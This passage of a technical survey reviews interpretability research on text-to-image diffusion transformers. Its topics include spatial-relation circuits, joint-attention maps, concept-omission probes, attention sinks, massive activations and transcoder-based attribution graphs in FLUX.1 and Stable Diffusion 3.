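With T5, the attention synopsis showed no clear relation head. To find out which words the model used, Wang and colleagues masked one token at a time in DiT-B's cross-attention. Masking the relation word had surprisingly little effect. Masking the first shape word lowered relation accuracy by 15%, and masking the second lowered shape, binding and relation accuracy by 50%. Masking the end token ruined the pictures.

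In "red square above blue circle", the model therefore seems to use the word "circle" to determine both what to draw and how to arrange the objects.

To find the relation inside the second shape word's vector, they modeled it as a sum of separate parts:

$$V = \mu + V_{\text{shape 2}} + V_{\text{color 2}} + V_{\text{shape 1}} + V_{\text{relation}} + \text{error},$$

where $\mu$ is the average vector. Each part is estimated from many captions. The second shape alone accounted for 37.5% of the variance in T5's vectors and the relation for 12.1%. The denoising network passes these vectors through a small MLP before cross-attention. After the MLP, the shares were 14.9% and 21.3%, so the network had made the relation more prominent.

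They then looked for heads that turn $V_{\text{relation}}$ into a gradient. For each head, they computed the attention scores between this vector and every position code, then measured the cosine similarity between the resulting map and an ideal gradient, after subtracting each map's average. For "left", the ideal gradient rises steadily toward the left edge. This search uses only the weights, without generating images. One of the strongest heads was L3H7, with an average similarity of −0.98. The negative sign means its gradient runs in the opposite direction, which makes sense for the second object because it belongs on the right when the first is on the left.

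Wang and colleagues also changed the relation inside the shape word. For the prompt "blue circle is to the lower left of red square", they subtracted the "lower left" vector from "square" and added three times the "lower right" vector. The circle moved to the lower right of the square, while the shapes and colors stayed the same. This is good causal evidence that the relation in this one token controls the layout, although the edit was stronger than the change that ordinary rewording would produce.

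### The effect of adding "the"

The training captions had no article before either object. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of adding "the" before the second one, as in "red square is above the blue circle". The table shows relation accuracy for DiT-B on the lenient measure and includes a version with CLIP that they trained as a further comparison.

| Text encoding | Trained wording | "The" added | "The" added and "is" removed |
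|---|---|---|---|
| Random embeddings with position | 84.3% | 86.2% | 84.2% |
| T5 | 80.8% | 49.8% | 40.0% |
| CLIP | 75.9% | 78.2% | 76.8% |

On a stricter measure that requires the exact direction, adding "the" reduced T5's accuracy from 74.9% to 30.6%, but the share of pictures with both shapes in the right colors rose from 82.0% to 89.4%. The first object now appeared on average 34 pixels to the left of the second, although the test included every direction equally. Color synonyms and changes of word order also harmed placement much more than they harmed shape or color.

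The cause appears to be a shift in T5's vector for the second shape word. Adding "the" moved this vector partly along the directions that represent spatial relations, and L3H7 responded as if the prompt had specified a different layout. L3H7's average similarity to the ideal gradient changed from −0.98 to 0.45. With random embeddings, adding "the" can change the vector for "circle" only by changing that word's position code.

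Wang and colleagues attribute the fragility to reading an object and its relation from a single token, but the CLIP results complicate this explanation. In a DiT-mini trained with CLIP, masking the second shape word again had the largest effect, while masking the relation word had little. Removing two heads that read the relation from the shape word made the placement nearly random. Yet the CLIP models were robust to "the". Reading both from one token may make a model vulnerable, but the failure also depends on how far the text encoder shifts that token when the wording changes. More varied training captions might have prevented it.

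A follow-up by Li and Wang, *A Two-Stage Cross-Attention Circuit for Spatial-Relation Binding in Small Diffusion Transformers*, also questions how completely T5 models bypass the relation word. They studied a DiT-mini with T5 on about 1,000 synthetic prompts and found two early heads, L0H0 and L1H2, that turn relation tokens into directional patterns on the image grid. Removing L0H0 alone cut spatial accuracy from 84% to 35%, and removing both heads lowered it by 64 percentage points. The choice of text encoder may therefore not fully determine which circuit a model learns.

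Li and Wang also found that the stage binding colors and shapes to objects was spread across the third layer. Removing that layer's contribution had almost no effect by itself but did considerable damage when they also removed the first layer's. The spatial circuit formed quickly between epochs 750 and 1,000 of training (an epoch is one pass through the data), and accuracy improved about 200 epochs later.

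### Tests on large models

The experiments with "the" suggest one reason large models misplace objects. A network may be able to place objects on the left or right, but a harmless change in wording may give it a misleading signal. This would be a different problem from the leaked colors in Stable Diffusion, since the small model kept the right colors and shapes.

A toy model can show that this kind of failure is possible, but not that it explains the errors of large models. Large models learn from varied captions and photographs in which some arrangements are much more common than others. They may also learn several circuits for the same relation.

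Wang and colleagues applied their methods to PixArt-Sigma, which also uses T5. They masked each word of the prompt on which the model was most accurate, "A dog is on the left of a human". Most of the spatial information came from the relation word, with some from the nouns. This result is closer to the circuit with random embeddings than to their T5 circuit, but it comes from only one prompt. They also searched the weights and found three candidate relation heads, but ablation tests would be needed to confirm the heads' role.

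In *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (2026), Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues ran a broader test. They replaced each word's vector with its average over unrelated sentences that had the same word in the same position. This keeps the word's meaning and position but removes information about the rest of the prompt. If a model depended on T5 to put "left" into the vector for "circle", it should lose most of its ability to place objects.

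The table shows accuracy on GenEval's prompts about relative position.

| Model | Normal text vectors | Vectors without context |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 27.8% | 23.8% |
| FLUX.1 [schnell] | 31.6% | 36.3% |
| FLUX.2 [klein], 4 billion parameters | 62.4% | 55.8% |

Accuracy changed little, and in FLUX.1 it rose. These models evidently do not need the text encoder to combine the relation with the object, which is evidence that the small T5 circuit does not directly apply to them. *DifFRACT* (2026) also fits this result, since it reports features in FLUX.1 that fire on the words "left" and "right" and can mirror the layout.

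But all three models use joint attention, so unlike the small PixArt models, they can still combine the words after the text encoder has finished. Spingarn and colleagues found that older U-Nets, which cannot do this either, failed almost completely without context. A vision-language model judged SDXL's pictures at least as faithful as the originals for only 4% of prompts. The test covered many kinds of prompts, so it does not show whether those U-Nets read spatial relations from the object words.

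## Joint text-image attention in Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX

Because Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX use joint attention, their text vectors keep changing while the image forms. This makes their attention maps harder to interpret than a U-Net's, but it also lets researchers look in the text vectors for information about the image.

### The four parts of the attention matrix

If the text tokens come first in the sequence, the attention matrix divides into four parts:

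$$A = \begin{pmatrix} A_{TT} & A_{TI} \\ A_{IT} & A_{II} \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first letter stands for the tokens that attend (the queries) and the second for the tokens they attend to (the keys). The last column gives each part's size in Stable Diffusion 3, with 154 text tokens and 4,096 image tokens.

| Part | Function | Share of the matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Text to text, $A_{TT}$ | Words draw on other words | 0.1% |
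| Text to image, $A_{TI}$ | Words draw on the picture | 3.5% |
| Image to text, $A_{IT}$ | The picture draws on words | 3.5% |
| Image to image, $A_{II}$ | Parts of the picture draw on each other | 92.9% |

*What Concepts Lie Within?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the image-to-text part of joint attention serves the same function as cross-attention in a U-Net. Despite its name, this part carries information from the text to the image.

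In joint attention, each image position divides its attention between text and image tokens. Suppose that at one position the exponentials of the scores add up to 30 for the text tokens and 70 for the image tokens, and that "cat" contributes 15 of the 30. Cross-attention, which covers only the text tokens, would give "cat" a weight of 15/30, or 50%, while joint attention gives it 15/100, or 15%. A word's attention map can therefore become darker just because the image tokens attend more to each other.

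*Seg4Diff* (2025) reports how Stable Diffusion 3 divides attention between text and image tokens across 50 prompts. Image tokens attended disproportionately to text, even though the image-to-text part of the attention matrix was roughly 40 times smaller than the image-to-image part. Text tokens attended mostly to each other.

The text-to-image part of joint attention, which has no counterpart in a U-Net, adds information from the picture to the text vectors in each block. In a U-Net, researchers can make a map for any word, even one that isn't in the prompt, by running it through the text encoder and comparing its key with the image queries. This is harder in an MM-DiT, because the word's vector first has to pass through the earlier blocks, and adding the word to the prompt would change the picture.

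### Concept tokens that leave the picture unchanged

*ConceptAttention* solves this problem with extra tokens that attend to the image while no image or prompt token attends to them. A user chooses single-word concepts such as "dragon" and "sky", which don't have to appear in the prompt:

1. T5 converts each concept into a starting vector.
2. In each double-stream block, the model's own text weights compute queries, keys and values for the concept tokens.
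3. The concept tokens attend to the image tokens and to each other. The image and prompt tokens ignore them, so the picture stays the same.
4. The block's other text layers update the concept vectors and pass them to the next block.

The maps do not come from attention weights. Instead, the method compares the attention outputs, which are the weighted sums of value vectors that each token receives. If $o_x$ contains the outputs for the image tokens and $o_c$ those for the concept tokens, the map is

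$$\phi = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl(o_x o_c^{\top}\bigr),$$

where the softmax runs over the concepts at each image position. If a position's dot product is 2 with "dragon" and 0 with "sky", it scores 0.88 for "dragon" and 0.12 for "sky". An image token and a concept token can match because they have gathered similar information, even if neither attends much to the other.

The researchers tested the maps on photographs with hand-drawn outlines. They added a medium amount of noise to each photograph, ran it through FLUX.1 [schnell], and averaged the maps from the last ten double-stream blocks. For photographs with one object, they supplied the object's name and background concepts such as "grass". The table shows the mean IoU with the outlines for the new method and some of the others they tested. DINO is an image network trained without labels, and TransInterp and TextSpan are methods for interpreting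 CLIP.

| Method | ImageNet-Segmentation | PascalVOC, one class | PascalVOC, several classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptAttention, FLUX.1 | 71.0% | 76.5% | 51.4% |
| Cross-attention maps, FLUX.1 | 59.9% | 54.8% | 27.0% |
| DAAM, SDXL | 64.6% | 56.0% | 11.0% |
| DAAM, Stable Diffusion 2 | 47.6% | 45.0% | – |
| DINO attention | 69.4% | 64.3% | – |
| TransInterp, CLIP | 62.0% | 57.1% | – |
| TextSpan, CLIP | 54.5% | 56.2% | 38.1% |

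The lead over DINO on ImageNet-Segmentation is small, and DINO doesn't receive the object's name. The lead is much larger for photographs with several classes, where a method has to tell objects apart as well as separate them from the background.

Much of the improvement comes from using the outputs. On ImageNet-Segmentation, comparing concepts and image patches by their outputs scored 71.0%, compared with 59.9% for attention weights and 29.7% for value vectors. Removing attention between the concept tokens lowered the score from 71.0% to 62.0%, perhaps because this attention makes the concepts more distinct from each other.

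However, the comparison with FLUX.1's own attention maps may overstate the benefit. Those maps come from the text-to-image part of the attention, which uses text queries and image keys. In Stable Diffusion 3, *Seg4Diff* found that text-to-image maps often covered only fragments of objects, while image-to-text maps covered whole objects.

The concept tokens don't affect the image, so their maps can't show that the model uses this information to generate it. Testing whether it does requires changing the attention between the prompt and the image.

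### Blocks where words and regions align

*Seg4Diff* identifies block 9 of Stable Diffusion 3 as especially important for connecting words with image regions. In this block, the text tokens' value vectors were much larger than those of the image tokens. The image tokens' queries and keys also formed groups that matched objects, whereas in most other blocks they mainly reflected position.

The block's image-to-text maps were also the most accurate for segmentation. The researchers gave the model a noisy photograph and a prompt listing its contents, such as "car mountain sky water", then assigned each image position to the word with the highest weight. On COCO-Object, this gave a mean IoU of 62.0%, compared with 57.3% for iSeg, which uses Stable Diffusion 1.5, and 52.7% for CorrCLIP, which uses CLIP. CorrCLIP did better on street scenes, with 49.9% against 26.5%. The task was harder for the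 CLIP-based methods, which had to choose from all the class names in the dataset.

The researchers tested whether block 9 matters for generation by blurring its image-to-text attention maps. They blurred across the prompt's tokens rather than across the image, replacing each token's weight with a nearly even average over that token and the two on each side. For example, if an image position gives "bear" a weight of 0.20 and the four nearby tokens 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, the weight of "bear" falls to about 0.06. The total attention to the text stays the same, but it no longer clearly favors one word.

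Blurring block 9 produced pictures unrelated to the prompt, while blurring other blocks caused minor damage and left the content mostly intact. This is causal evidence that generation depends on which words the image tokens attend to in block 9, though most of the evidence is example images. Using the blurred run as a negative example, by pushing the noise estimate away from it as in classifier-free guidance, improved the pictures.

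Stable Diffusion 3.5 showed the same pattern at block 9, and FLUX.1 [dev] at blocks 12 and 17. Other blocks are also influential. *FAIRFLOW* identified blocks in Stable Diffusion 3 that act as hubs for gender and race, and the strongest were near the beginning and end of the network. The two studies changed different activations and looked for different effects, so a block that is important for matching words to objects may be less important for a person's appearance.

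The researchers then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3 with an extra loss that trained block 9's maps to match object outlines. Training on 10,000 COCO images raised the maps' segmentation score on COCO-Object from 62.0% to 62.9%. The generated images improved only slightly in CLIP score on COCO captions, from 26.06 to 26.23, and their score for two-dimensional spatial relations fell from 0.244 to 0.230.

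### Text tokens and missing objects

An MM-DiT can leave out an object that the prompt names. Baek, Lew and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, examined whether the object's text token contains information about the omission. They generated pictures with FLUX.1 [dev] from prompts such as "a photo of a car and a book" and recorded the key vectors for "car" and "book" in all 1,368 attention heads. For each head, they trained a linear probe to predict whether the object would appear in the finished picture.

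The best head's probe was right 91.0% of the time, and the probes for 300 heads exceeded 80%. Most of the accurate heads were in the middle layers. Probes in the earliest layers did little better than chance. The keys there already identify the word, so a probe that had only learned which objects the model tends to omit should have worked in those layers too. This is evidence that the successful probes learned more than that.

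The probes' predictions also changed as the image formed. In one example, a book became recognizable in the predicted image at the fourth step and a car at the fifth, and the predicted probability for each object began to rise at the step when that object became recognizable. The text vector evidently picks up information about its object from the image tokens.

Baek and colleagues then changed the keys. They calculated the average difference between keys for missing and present objects, scaled it to a length of 1, and used this direction $\theta$ to shift the object's key:

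$$k' = k + \alpha\,\sigma\,\theta .$$

Here $\sigma$ is the normal spread of the keys along $\theta$, and the strength $\alpha$ was 5 for FLUX.1. The shift was applied in the 300 best heads during the first 15 of 30 steps. It makes an object's key more like that of a missing object, yet the object appeared more often. The table shows the share of successful pictures for prompts with two to six objects.

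| Change to FLUX.1 [dev] | Two | Three | Four | Five | Six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 63% | 44% | 29% | 18% |
| Omission direction, 300 best heads | 92% | 71% | 64% | 40% | 40% |
| Opposite direction, same heads | 72% | 40% | 15% | 6% | 2% |
| Random direction, same heads | 84% | 65% | 53% | 32% | 30% |
| Omission direction, 300 random heads | 82% | 67% | 55% | 31% | 17% |
| Omission direction, 300 worst heads | 81% | 60% | 47% | 22% | 15% |

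The opposite direction made omissions much more common, which is good evidence that the original direction matters. But with six objects, a random direction produced more than half of the improvement, so part of the effect doesn't depend on the signal the probes found.

A more specific test used 100 pictures with missing objects. Shifting the key of a missing object made it appear in 70% of the new pictures, while shifting the keys of objects already present made the missing object appear in only 14%. The effect therefore depends mainly on which word's key is shifted.

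Baek and colleagues suggest that a stronger omission signal leads the model to generate the object. But the shift changes only the word's key vector, not its value vector, so within the layer it can work only by redistributing attention, probably toward that word. If so, it resembles Attend-and-Excite, which increases attention to neglected words in a U-Net.

The method also reduced omissions in Stable Diffusion 3.5, where accuracy with six objects rose from 24% to 35%. Also applying the shift to adjectives improved FLUX.1's shape and texture scores. A strong shift sometimes produced too many copies of an object.

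### Heads that respond to particular concepts

Zhang and colleagues measured how strongly each attention head of FLUX.1 [dev] responds to a word. Their sensitivity score is the average image-to-text attention weight for that word over the 5% of image positions where the weight is highest. They use only these positions because an object usually fills a small part of the image.

Across 1,500 prompts covering 100 kinds of objects, the most sensitive 5% of heads, about 68 of them, accounted for 78.2% of the total sensitivity. For the word "nude", the sensitive heads were mainly in blocks 6 to 27.

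Setting the attention to "nude" to zero in the most sensitive 5% of heads removed the nudity from the picture, while doing so in the least sensitive 99% did not. This suggests that a few heads pass on most of the word's influence, but the published evidence comes from one example prompt.

They also combined a word's sensitivity in all 1,368 heads into one vector. A program that found the most similar vector among the training examples identified the object 98.7% of the time. However, each object appeared in 15 prompts and the same words could occur in both the training and test sets, so the vector may partly identify the word itself instead of the content the model is about to generate.

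Their safety method uses these vectors to find risky words during generation and reduces attention to them, especially in the sensitive heads. On 100 sexual prompts, it reduced a nudity detector's detections to 45.9% of the original number, compared with 61.3% for the best other method they tested. The heads are therefore useful for control, though that control is incomplete.

### Attention sinks at boundaries and corners

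In *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used 1,618 prompts to look for attention sinks in the diffusion transformers FLUX.1 [dev] and Z-Image. Sinks are tokens that receive far more attention than average.

In language models, the main sink is usually the first token. In these two generators, the first token was the strongest sink in fewer than 1% of heads. The common sinks in FLUX.1 were at fixed places in the sequence:

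- Text position 7 was the strongest sink in 13.0% of heads.
- Position 511, the last text token before the image begins, was the strongest in 6.1%.
- Position 4544, the bottom-left corner of the picture, was the strongest in 3.0%.

Z-Image puts the image tokens before the text tokens. It also had a strong attention sink at the boundary between them, and its image tokens had a peak at the top-left corner.

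Li and colleagues then intervened on the 50 heads whose attention was most concentrated on a single token. The table shows the average change in four scores for prompt alignment and image quality.

| Intervention | FLUX.1 | Z-Image |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly reduce attention to the sinks | −0.19% | −0.36% |
| Set the sinks' value vectors to zero | −0.71% | −0.58% |
| Remove the 50 heads | −4.19% | −2.36% |

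In a separate test, removing the three FLUX.1 sink tokens throughout denoising had little effect on benchmark scores. GenEval fell from 67.1 to 64.8, while DPG-Bench, which has longer prompts, rose from 83.7 to 84.2.

Removing whole heads does more damage, but it also removes everything else those heads compute. In Z-Image, removing 50 random heads lowered the average by 1.84%, and removing the 50 heads with the weakest sinks lowered it by 1.60%, so most of the 2.36% loss may come from removing any 50 heads. This fits Wu and Summa's argument, cited by Li and colleagues, that sinks in diffusion transformers are not essential for matching the prompt.

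Adding a trained token with no meaning of its own to FLUX.1 raised the GenEval score from 67.1 to 68.9. However, the token rarely replaced the existing attention sinks. It became the strongest sink in only 0.5% of heads, while text position 7 remained the strongest in 12.4%.

These sinks seem to differ from the template tokens in Qwen-Image, which also receive a large share of attention but help maintain the object's identity.

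### The disagreement over massive activations

A few channels, or positions in the residual stream vector, have far larger values than the rest. Researchers call these values massive activations. Two studies disagree on whether these channels affect what a picture shows or only its fine detail.

*Massive Activations Are the Key to Local Detail Synthesis in Diffusion Transformers* (Gan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that massive activations occur in the same channels at every image token. In Stable Diffusion 3, the main channel was number 810 of 1,536. The average size of its activation was about 150 for all 1,000 prompts tested but grew steadily during denoising, so it depends much more on the denoising step than on the prompt.

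They traced this pattern to the factors that scale each block's update before the model adds it to the residual stream. A small network computes these factors from the denoising step and the pooled text vector, and the factor for channel 810 is unusually large.

When Gan and colleagues set the massive channels to zero after a single block, the pictures kept their objects, colors and layout but lost textures and small features such as eyes and hair. The altered pictures scored higher than the originals on CLIP about half the time, so their content still matched the prompt, but they scored higher on a measure that predicts human preferences in only 2.8% of comparisons. Setting the same number of other channels to zero had almost no visible effect.

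Turri, Bucciarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture*, conclude that massive activations carry much of a picture's meaning. In five models, including FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image, they removed the channels with the largest average values at every layer and denoising step. Image quality and agreement with the prompt both dropped sharply. Removing the channels with the smallest values had little effect.

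The 12 largest channels in the image tokens of FLUX.2 [klein] were used to divide each picture into two regions. The brighter region matched the main subject with an intersection over union (IoU) of up to about 0.5, compared with about 0.2 for the smallest channels.

In their third experiment, they generated two images from the same noise with different prompts, copying the largest channels from one run (the source) into the other (the target). In the image tokens, they changed only the subject's region. The resulting image moved toward the source prompt but kept much of the target's content. This is stronger evidence that the channels carry meaning than the removal experiments gave, because recognizable content from the source prompt appeared in the image. But they also copied channels in the text tokens, so the image channels may not have carried all of that content.

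| | Gan and colleagues | Turri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Channels | One or two fixed channels per model | The largest channels in each layer, chosen for each image |
| Where they set them to zero | After one block | At all layers |
| Effect on content | Small | Large |
| Comparison | Random other channels | The smallest channels |

Both sets of results can be correct because the experiments differ. If researchers clear a channel after one block, later blocks can fill it again. Clearing it at every layer prevents this and affects more channels. Gan and colleagues' results therefore show that a picture's content can survive a brief disruption, but they don't show that the channels carry no information about it.

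A channel whose values depend on the denoising step could also help determine what the image depicts. Suppose a channel averages 150 at a given step for every prompt, but is 155 over a cat and 148 over the background. The difference would outline the cat even though the average doesn't depend on the prompt. Copying the channel from another run at the same step would transfer that run's outline without changing the average.

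Neither comparison in the table fully isolates what the channels contain, because zeroing a value of 150 is a much larger change than zeroing a value near 1. Zeroing the large value also rescales every other channel, because normalization divides a token's vector by the standard deviation of its entries. If one of 1,536 channels is 150 and the others have a standard deviation of 1, the overall standard deviation is about 4. Setting the large channel to zero reduces it to about 1, so the other channels enter the next layer about four times as large. This change in scale may cause some of the lost texture or content. Copying channels between runs at the same step largely avoids the problem, because the swapped values are similar in size.

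## Tracing circuits of features in FLUX.1

A probe can show that FLUX.1's activations contain information about a missing book, but not which earlier features produced that information. *DifFRACT* (first released June 2026, later revised) traces such connections in FLUX.1 [schnell], using a method adapted from research on language models. For a feature that fires on red regions of the picture, it estimates how much each earlier feature contributed, including features that respond to words in the prompt.

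### Following a feature through an MLP

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes the activations at one place in the network. To learn how a feature before an MLP layer affects a feature after it, researchers have to account for the MLP's nonlinear neurons. Suppose a feature adds 1 to the input of a neuron that outputs zero for negative inputs and passes on positive ones unchanged. If the rest of the neuron's input is −3, the total rises to −2 and the output stays at 0. If the rest is 2, the output rises from 2 to 3. The rest of the input depends on the prompt, so the same feature can change the neuron's output for one prompt and have no effect for another. A typical SAE feature also involves a great many neurons.

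Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, conclude that tests on single inputs can't reveal how an MLP connects SAE features in general. They use a transcoder instead, which predicts the MLP's output from its input and so replaces the MLP's neurons with a much larger set of features, most of which are inactive at any one time. Each feature $i$ has an encoder vector $e_i$, which determines how strongly it responds to the input, and a decoder vector $d_i$, which it adds to the output. If feature $i$ has the activation $z_i$, its direct contribution to a feature $j$ in a later layer, at the same token, is

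$$z_i\,(d_i\cdot e_j).$$

Only $z_i$ depends on the input. The product $d_i\cdot e_j$ comes from the trained weights, so it describes the connection for every input.

Transcoder features seem about as interpretable as SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues inspected 50 random features of each kind from a small language model without knowing which were which. They could interpret 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features.

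### Transcoders that take the denoising step into account

For FLUX.1 [schnell], the researchers trained 32 transcoders, one for the text tokens and one for the image tokens in each of the first 16 double-stream blocks. Each transcoder takes an input of 3,072 numbers and has 49,152 features. Depending on the block, an average of 82 to 605 features are active at an image token and 23 to 394 at a text token.

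The model uses the same MLP at all four denoising steps, but the activations change between steps. Each transcoder therefore rescales and shifts its input by amounts that depend on the step, as TIDE does for SAEs, before a ReLU layer computes the feature activations. In a test on two blocks, removing this adjustment made almost no difference for image tokens. For text tokens, removing it roughly doubled the error in one block, and in the other the transcoder needed 3.5 to 5.3 times as many active features to reach a similar error.

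The transcoders matched or slightly outperformed SAEs of similar sparsity at reproducing the MLPs' outputs. When the researchers replaced all 32 MLPs with transcoders at once, the pictures kept their overall composition but differed in textures and small objects. The cosine similarity between the final latents and the originals averaged 0.78.

The features the researchers displayed responded to different things at different depths. Image features fired on edges, grids and colors in block 6, on cat eyes, hands, shadows and reflections in block 12, and on larger parts of the composition, such as the surface under the objects, in block 18. Nearly all the text features in block 6 matched a recognizable word or topic, while most of those in block 18 fired on the end-of-sequence token or other tokens with little content. The researchers chose features with strong peaks in activity, so these may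 be easier to interpret than average.

The *DifFRACT* release on Hugging Face includes the trained transcoders and the SAEs used for comparison.

### The replacement model and the attribution graph

The transcoders make the MLPs easier to follow, but attention and normalization layers are also nonlinear. The researchers deal with these by building a replacement model for one prompt and one denoising step:

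1. They run FLUX.1 and store its attention weights, the numbers by which its normalization layers divide, and the error of each transcoder.
2. They replace each MLP with its transcoder and add back the stored error.
3. They keep the attention weights and the normalization divisors fixed. Tokens still pass information to each other, but by a fixed linear rule.
4. They choose a target feature and calculate how much each earlier feature contributed to its preactivation, the value that goes into the ReLU.

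With the errors added back, the replacement model reproduces the original's output almost exactly. This is true by construction, so it doesn't show that the features explain the output.

The contribution of an earlier feature $i$ to a target $j$ is

$$A_{i\to j}=z_i\,\bigl[(g\odot\text{gate})\cdot d_i\bigr].$$

Here $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and *gate* contains the factors by which FLUX.1 scales the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream. The vector $g$ is the gradient of the target's preactivation with respect to the residual stream after the earlier feature's block. The program computes $g$ by backpropagating from the target through the fixed attention layers. Because these layers join text and image tokens, a feature at a word can contribute to a feature at an image position.

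As an invented example with three numbers per token, let the target be a feature for red, with $g=(2,1,0)$ and $\text{gate}=(0.5,1,1)$. Their product is $(1,1,0)$. Two text features contribute:

| Text feature | Activation $z$ | Decoder vector $d$ | Product with $(1,1,0)$ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop sign" | 5 | $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ | 1.4 | 7.0 |
| "white" | 4 | $(-0.8, 0, 0.6)$ | −0.8 | −3.2 |

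If the constant part of the preactivation is −1, the total is 2.8 and the red feature is active. Without the contribution from "stop sign", the total would be −4.2 and the red feature would be off.

The transcoder errors and the block inputs (the prompt's text vectors and the noisy latent) also contribute to the target's preactivation. Before the program discards small values, all the contributions add up exactly to the preactivation minus its constant part.

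The program then repeats the calculation for the most influential sources, then for their sources, and so on, up to 1,000 features. The result is an attribution graph, with features as nodes and contributions as connections. After the program merges copies of the same feature at different positions and removes weak connections, the median graph for an image feature has 310 nodes. Researchers then group related features and form a hypothesis about what the group does.

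Each graph holds for only one prompt and one step, because $g$ depends on the stored attention weights. The language-model formula was more general, because its connection strengths depended only on trained weights.

To test a hypothesis, the researchers multiply the activations of chosen features in the original model and see how the picture changes. They usually suppress features with multipliers between −15 and −80. A multiplier of −30 reverses a feature's contribution and makes it 30 times as large, so a successful edit is weak evidence of what the feature does at its normal strength. Annotators judged most of the results without knowing which features had been changed.

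### From text to image in four steps

The researchers traced 20 image features at each of the four denoising steps. Text sources supplied 89.9% of the attribution at the first step and 5.4% at the last, measured by the absolute size of the contributions. The share of connections that link text and image features fell from 14.9% to 2.0%.

They repeated the analysis on FLUX.1 [dev] with 50 steps and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with 40. They trained 32 new transcoders for each model and compared steps with similar noise levels, on a scale where 1 is pure noise.

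| Noise level | Text share, FLUX.1 [schnell] | Text share, FLUX.1 [dev] | Text share, Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.9% | 77.9% | 91.5% |
| About 0.75 | 28.6% | 19.6% | 69.0% |
| About 0.5 | 11.1% | 10.8% | 56.2% |
| About 0.25 | 5.4% | 6.1% | 36.1% |

The shift is nearly the same in both FLUX.1 models but much slower in Stable Diffusion 3.5. At the highest noise level, about half of the attribution in Stable Diffusion 3.5 came from the prompt's text vectors without passing through any text feature. At the lowest level, 17% still did, compared with about 1% in the FLUX.1 models.

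The prompt can substantially influence the finished picture even when the text share is low late in denoising. By then, the latent already contains a cat that the text helped to create, and in the graph for a late step, that cat counts as an image source.

The researchers therefore tested at which steps the text features matter. They multiplied a group of text features for "cat" by −30, using 12 prompts with three starting noises each. Doing this at the first two steps removed the cat from 26 of 36 images (72.2%), while doing it at the last two steps removed it from none. Both tests used the same strength, unlike the similar experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.4, so the difference must come from the timing.

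### A white stop sign

Given the prompt "a white stop sign on the road", FLUX.1 [schnell] often draws a red sign. The researchers examined an image feature in block 10 that activates on red regions, whatever the object. In this feature's graph, text features that respond to "stop sign" increased its activation, because stop signs are usually red, while those that respond to "white" decreased it. When the first influence was stronger, the sign came out red.

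This suggests suppressing the red feature together with the text features that activate it. In the paper's first version, doing so worked better than suppressing the red feature alone. But it also changed more features, so the advantage may not have come from the graph.

The revised version compares sets of equal size, each containing the red feature and three companions from the text stream, all multiplied by −80. One set takes its companions from the graph. Another takes text features that tend to be active alongside the red feature across 48 prompts, which requires no graph. The test used eight prompts for objects in unusual colors, with 30 starting noises each. The unaltered model already drew the requested color in 36.2% of the images.

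With companions from the graph, 82.1% of the images had the requested color, compared with 76.7% for companions chosen by co-activation, but this difference is not statistically significant. The graph's companions destroyed the object in 13.8% of images, compared with 21.7% for co-activation. However, only one annotator labeled these images. When a vision-language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, judged them, the gap in destroyed objects shrank from 7.9 to 2.5 percentage points and was no longer significant.

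The same vision-language model evaluated the results for the other two generators. The next table includes only cases in which that model classified the object as red before the intervention.

| Companions of the red feature | FLUX.1 [schnell]: requested color | Destroyed | FLUX.1 [dev]: requested color | Destroyed | Stable Diffusion 3.5: requested color | Destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
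| None | 21.6% | 0.0% | 19.3% | 2.4% | 22.2% | 0.0% |
| Most active on the prompt's words | 52.3% | 0.0% | 19.3% | 42.2% | 36.4% | 1.0% |
| Contrast with a neutral prompt | 17.1% | 82.0% | 22.9% | 77.1% | 24.2% | 63.6% |
| Co-activation | 72.1% | 18.0% | 62.7% | 31.3% | 41.4% | 57.6% |
| Attribution graph | 79.3% | 13.5% | 81.9% | 7.2% | 65.7% | 33.3% |

The graph's companions produced the requested color most often in all three models. The best evidence for using a graph comes from FLUX.1 [dev], where it outperformed co-activation by 19 percentage points and destroyed far fewer objects. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, the graph's companions still destroyed a third of the objects. These results all come from the same eight prompts.

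The researchers also looked for the cause of leaked colors. For "a red apple and a blue cup", the graph of a blue image feature included a few red text features, with contributions 10 to 100 times weaker than the main ones. In a test with 16 prompts, amplifying such features 30-fold turned the blue object red in 25% of images and its surroundings red in 62.5%. This is weak evidence that these features cause ordinary leakage, because amplifying "red" enough could add red to many pictures.

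### Concepts, context and suppression

Another test separates features for an object from features for things associated with it. The concept feature for a baseball bat fires on the words "baseball bat". The researchers used its graph to find context features, which fire on related words such as "batter" and "glove" but not on the object's name. They suppressed each set of features with a multiplier of −15 on 16 prompts with three starting noises each.

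| Features suppressed | Shape remains, but no longer looks like a baseball bat | Object replaced or gone |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | 27.1% | 45.8% |
| Context | 87.5% | 6.3% |

Suppressing the concept often turned the bat into something related, such as a ball, while suppressing the context usually left a plain wooden stick. Suppressing both left a recognizable bat in only 2.1% of the images.

The 87.5% figure depends heavily on who judges the images. The vision-language model still labeled many of the sticks as clear bats, which put the rate at 37.5%, though its labels also showed this outcome more often for context features than for concept features. The three human annotators agreed with each other much more than with the model. Unlike the color test, this test didn't include a comparison with related features chosen without a graph, so it doesn't show that a graph is needed to find such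 features.

Contributions can also be negative. In the graph of a cat feature, the researchers found a text feature in block 7 that fires on the word "dog" and pushes many cat features down. They proposed that it keeps cats out of pictures of dogs, and tested this on 12 dog prompts with three starting noises each:

- Reversing the suppressor feature alone never produced a cat.
- Suppressing the dog features alone produced a cat in 2.8% of images.
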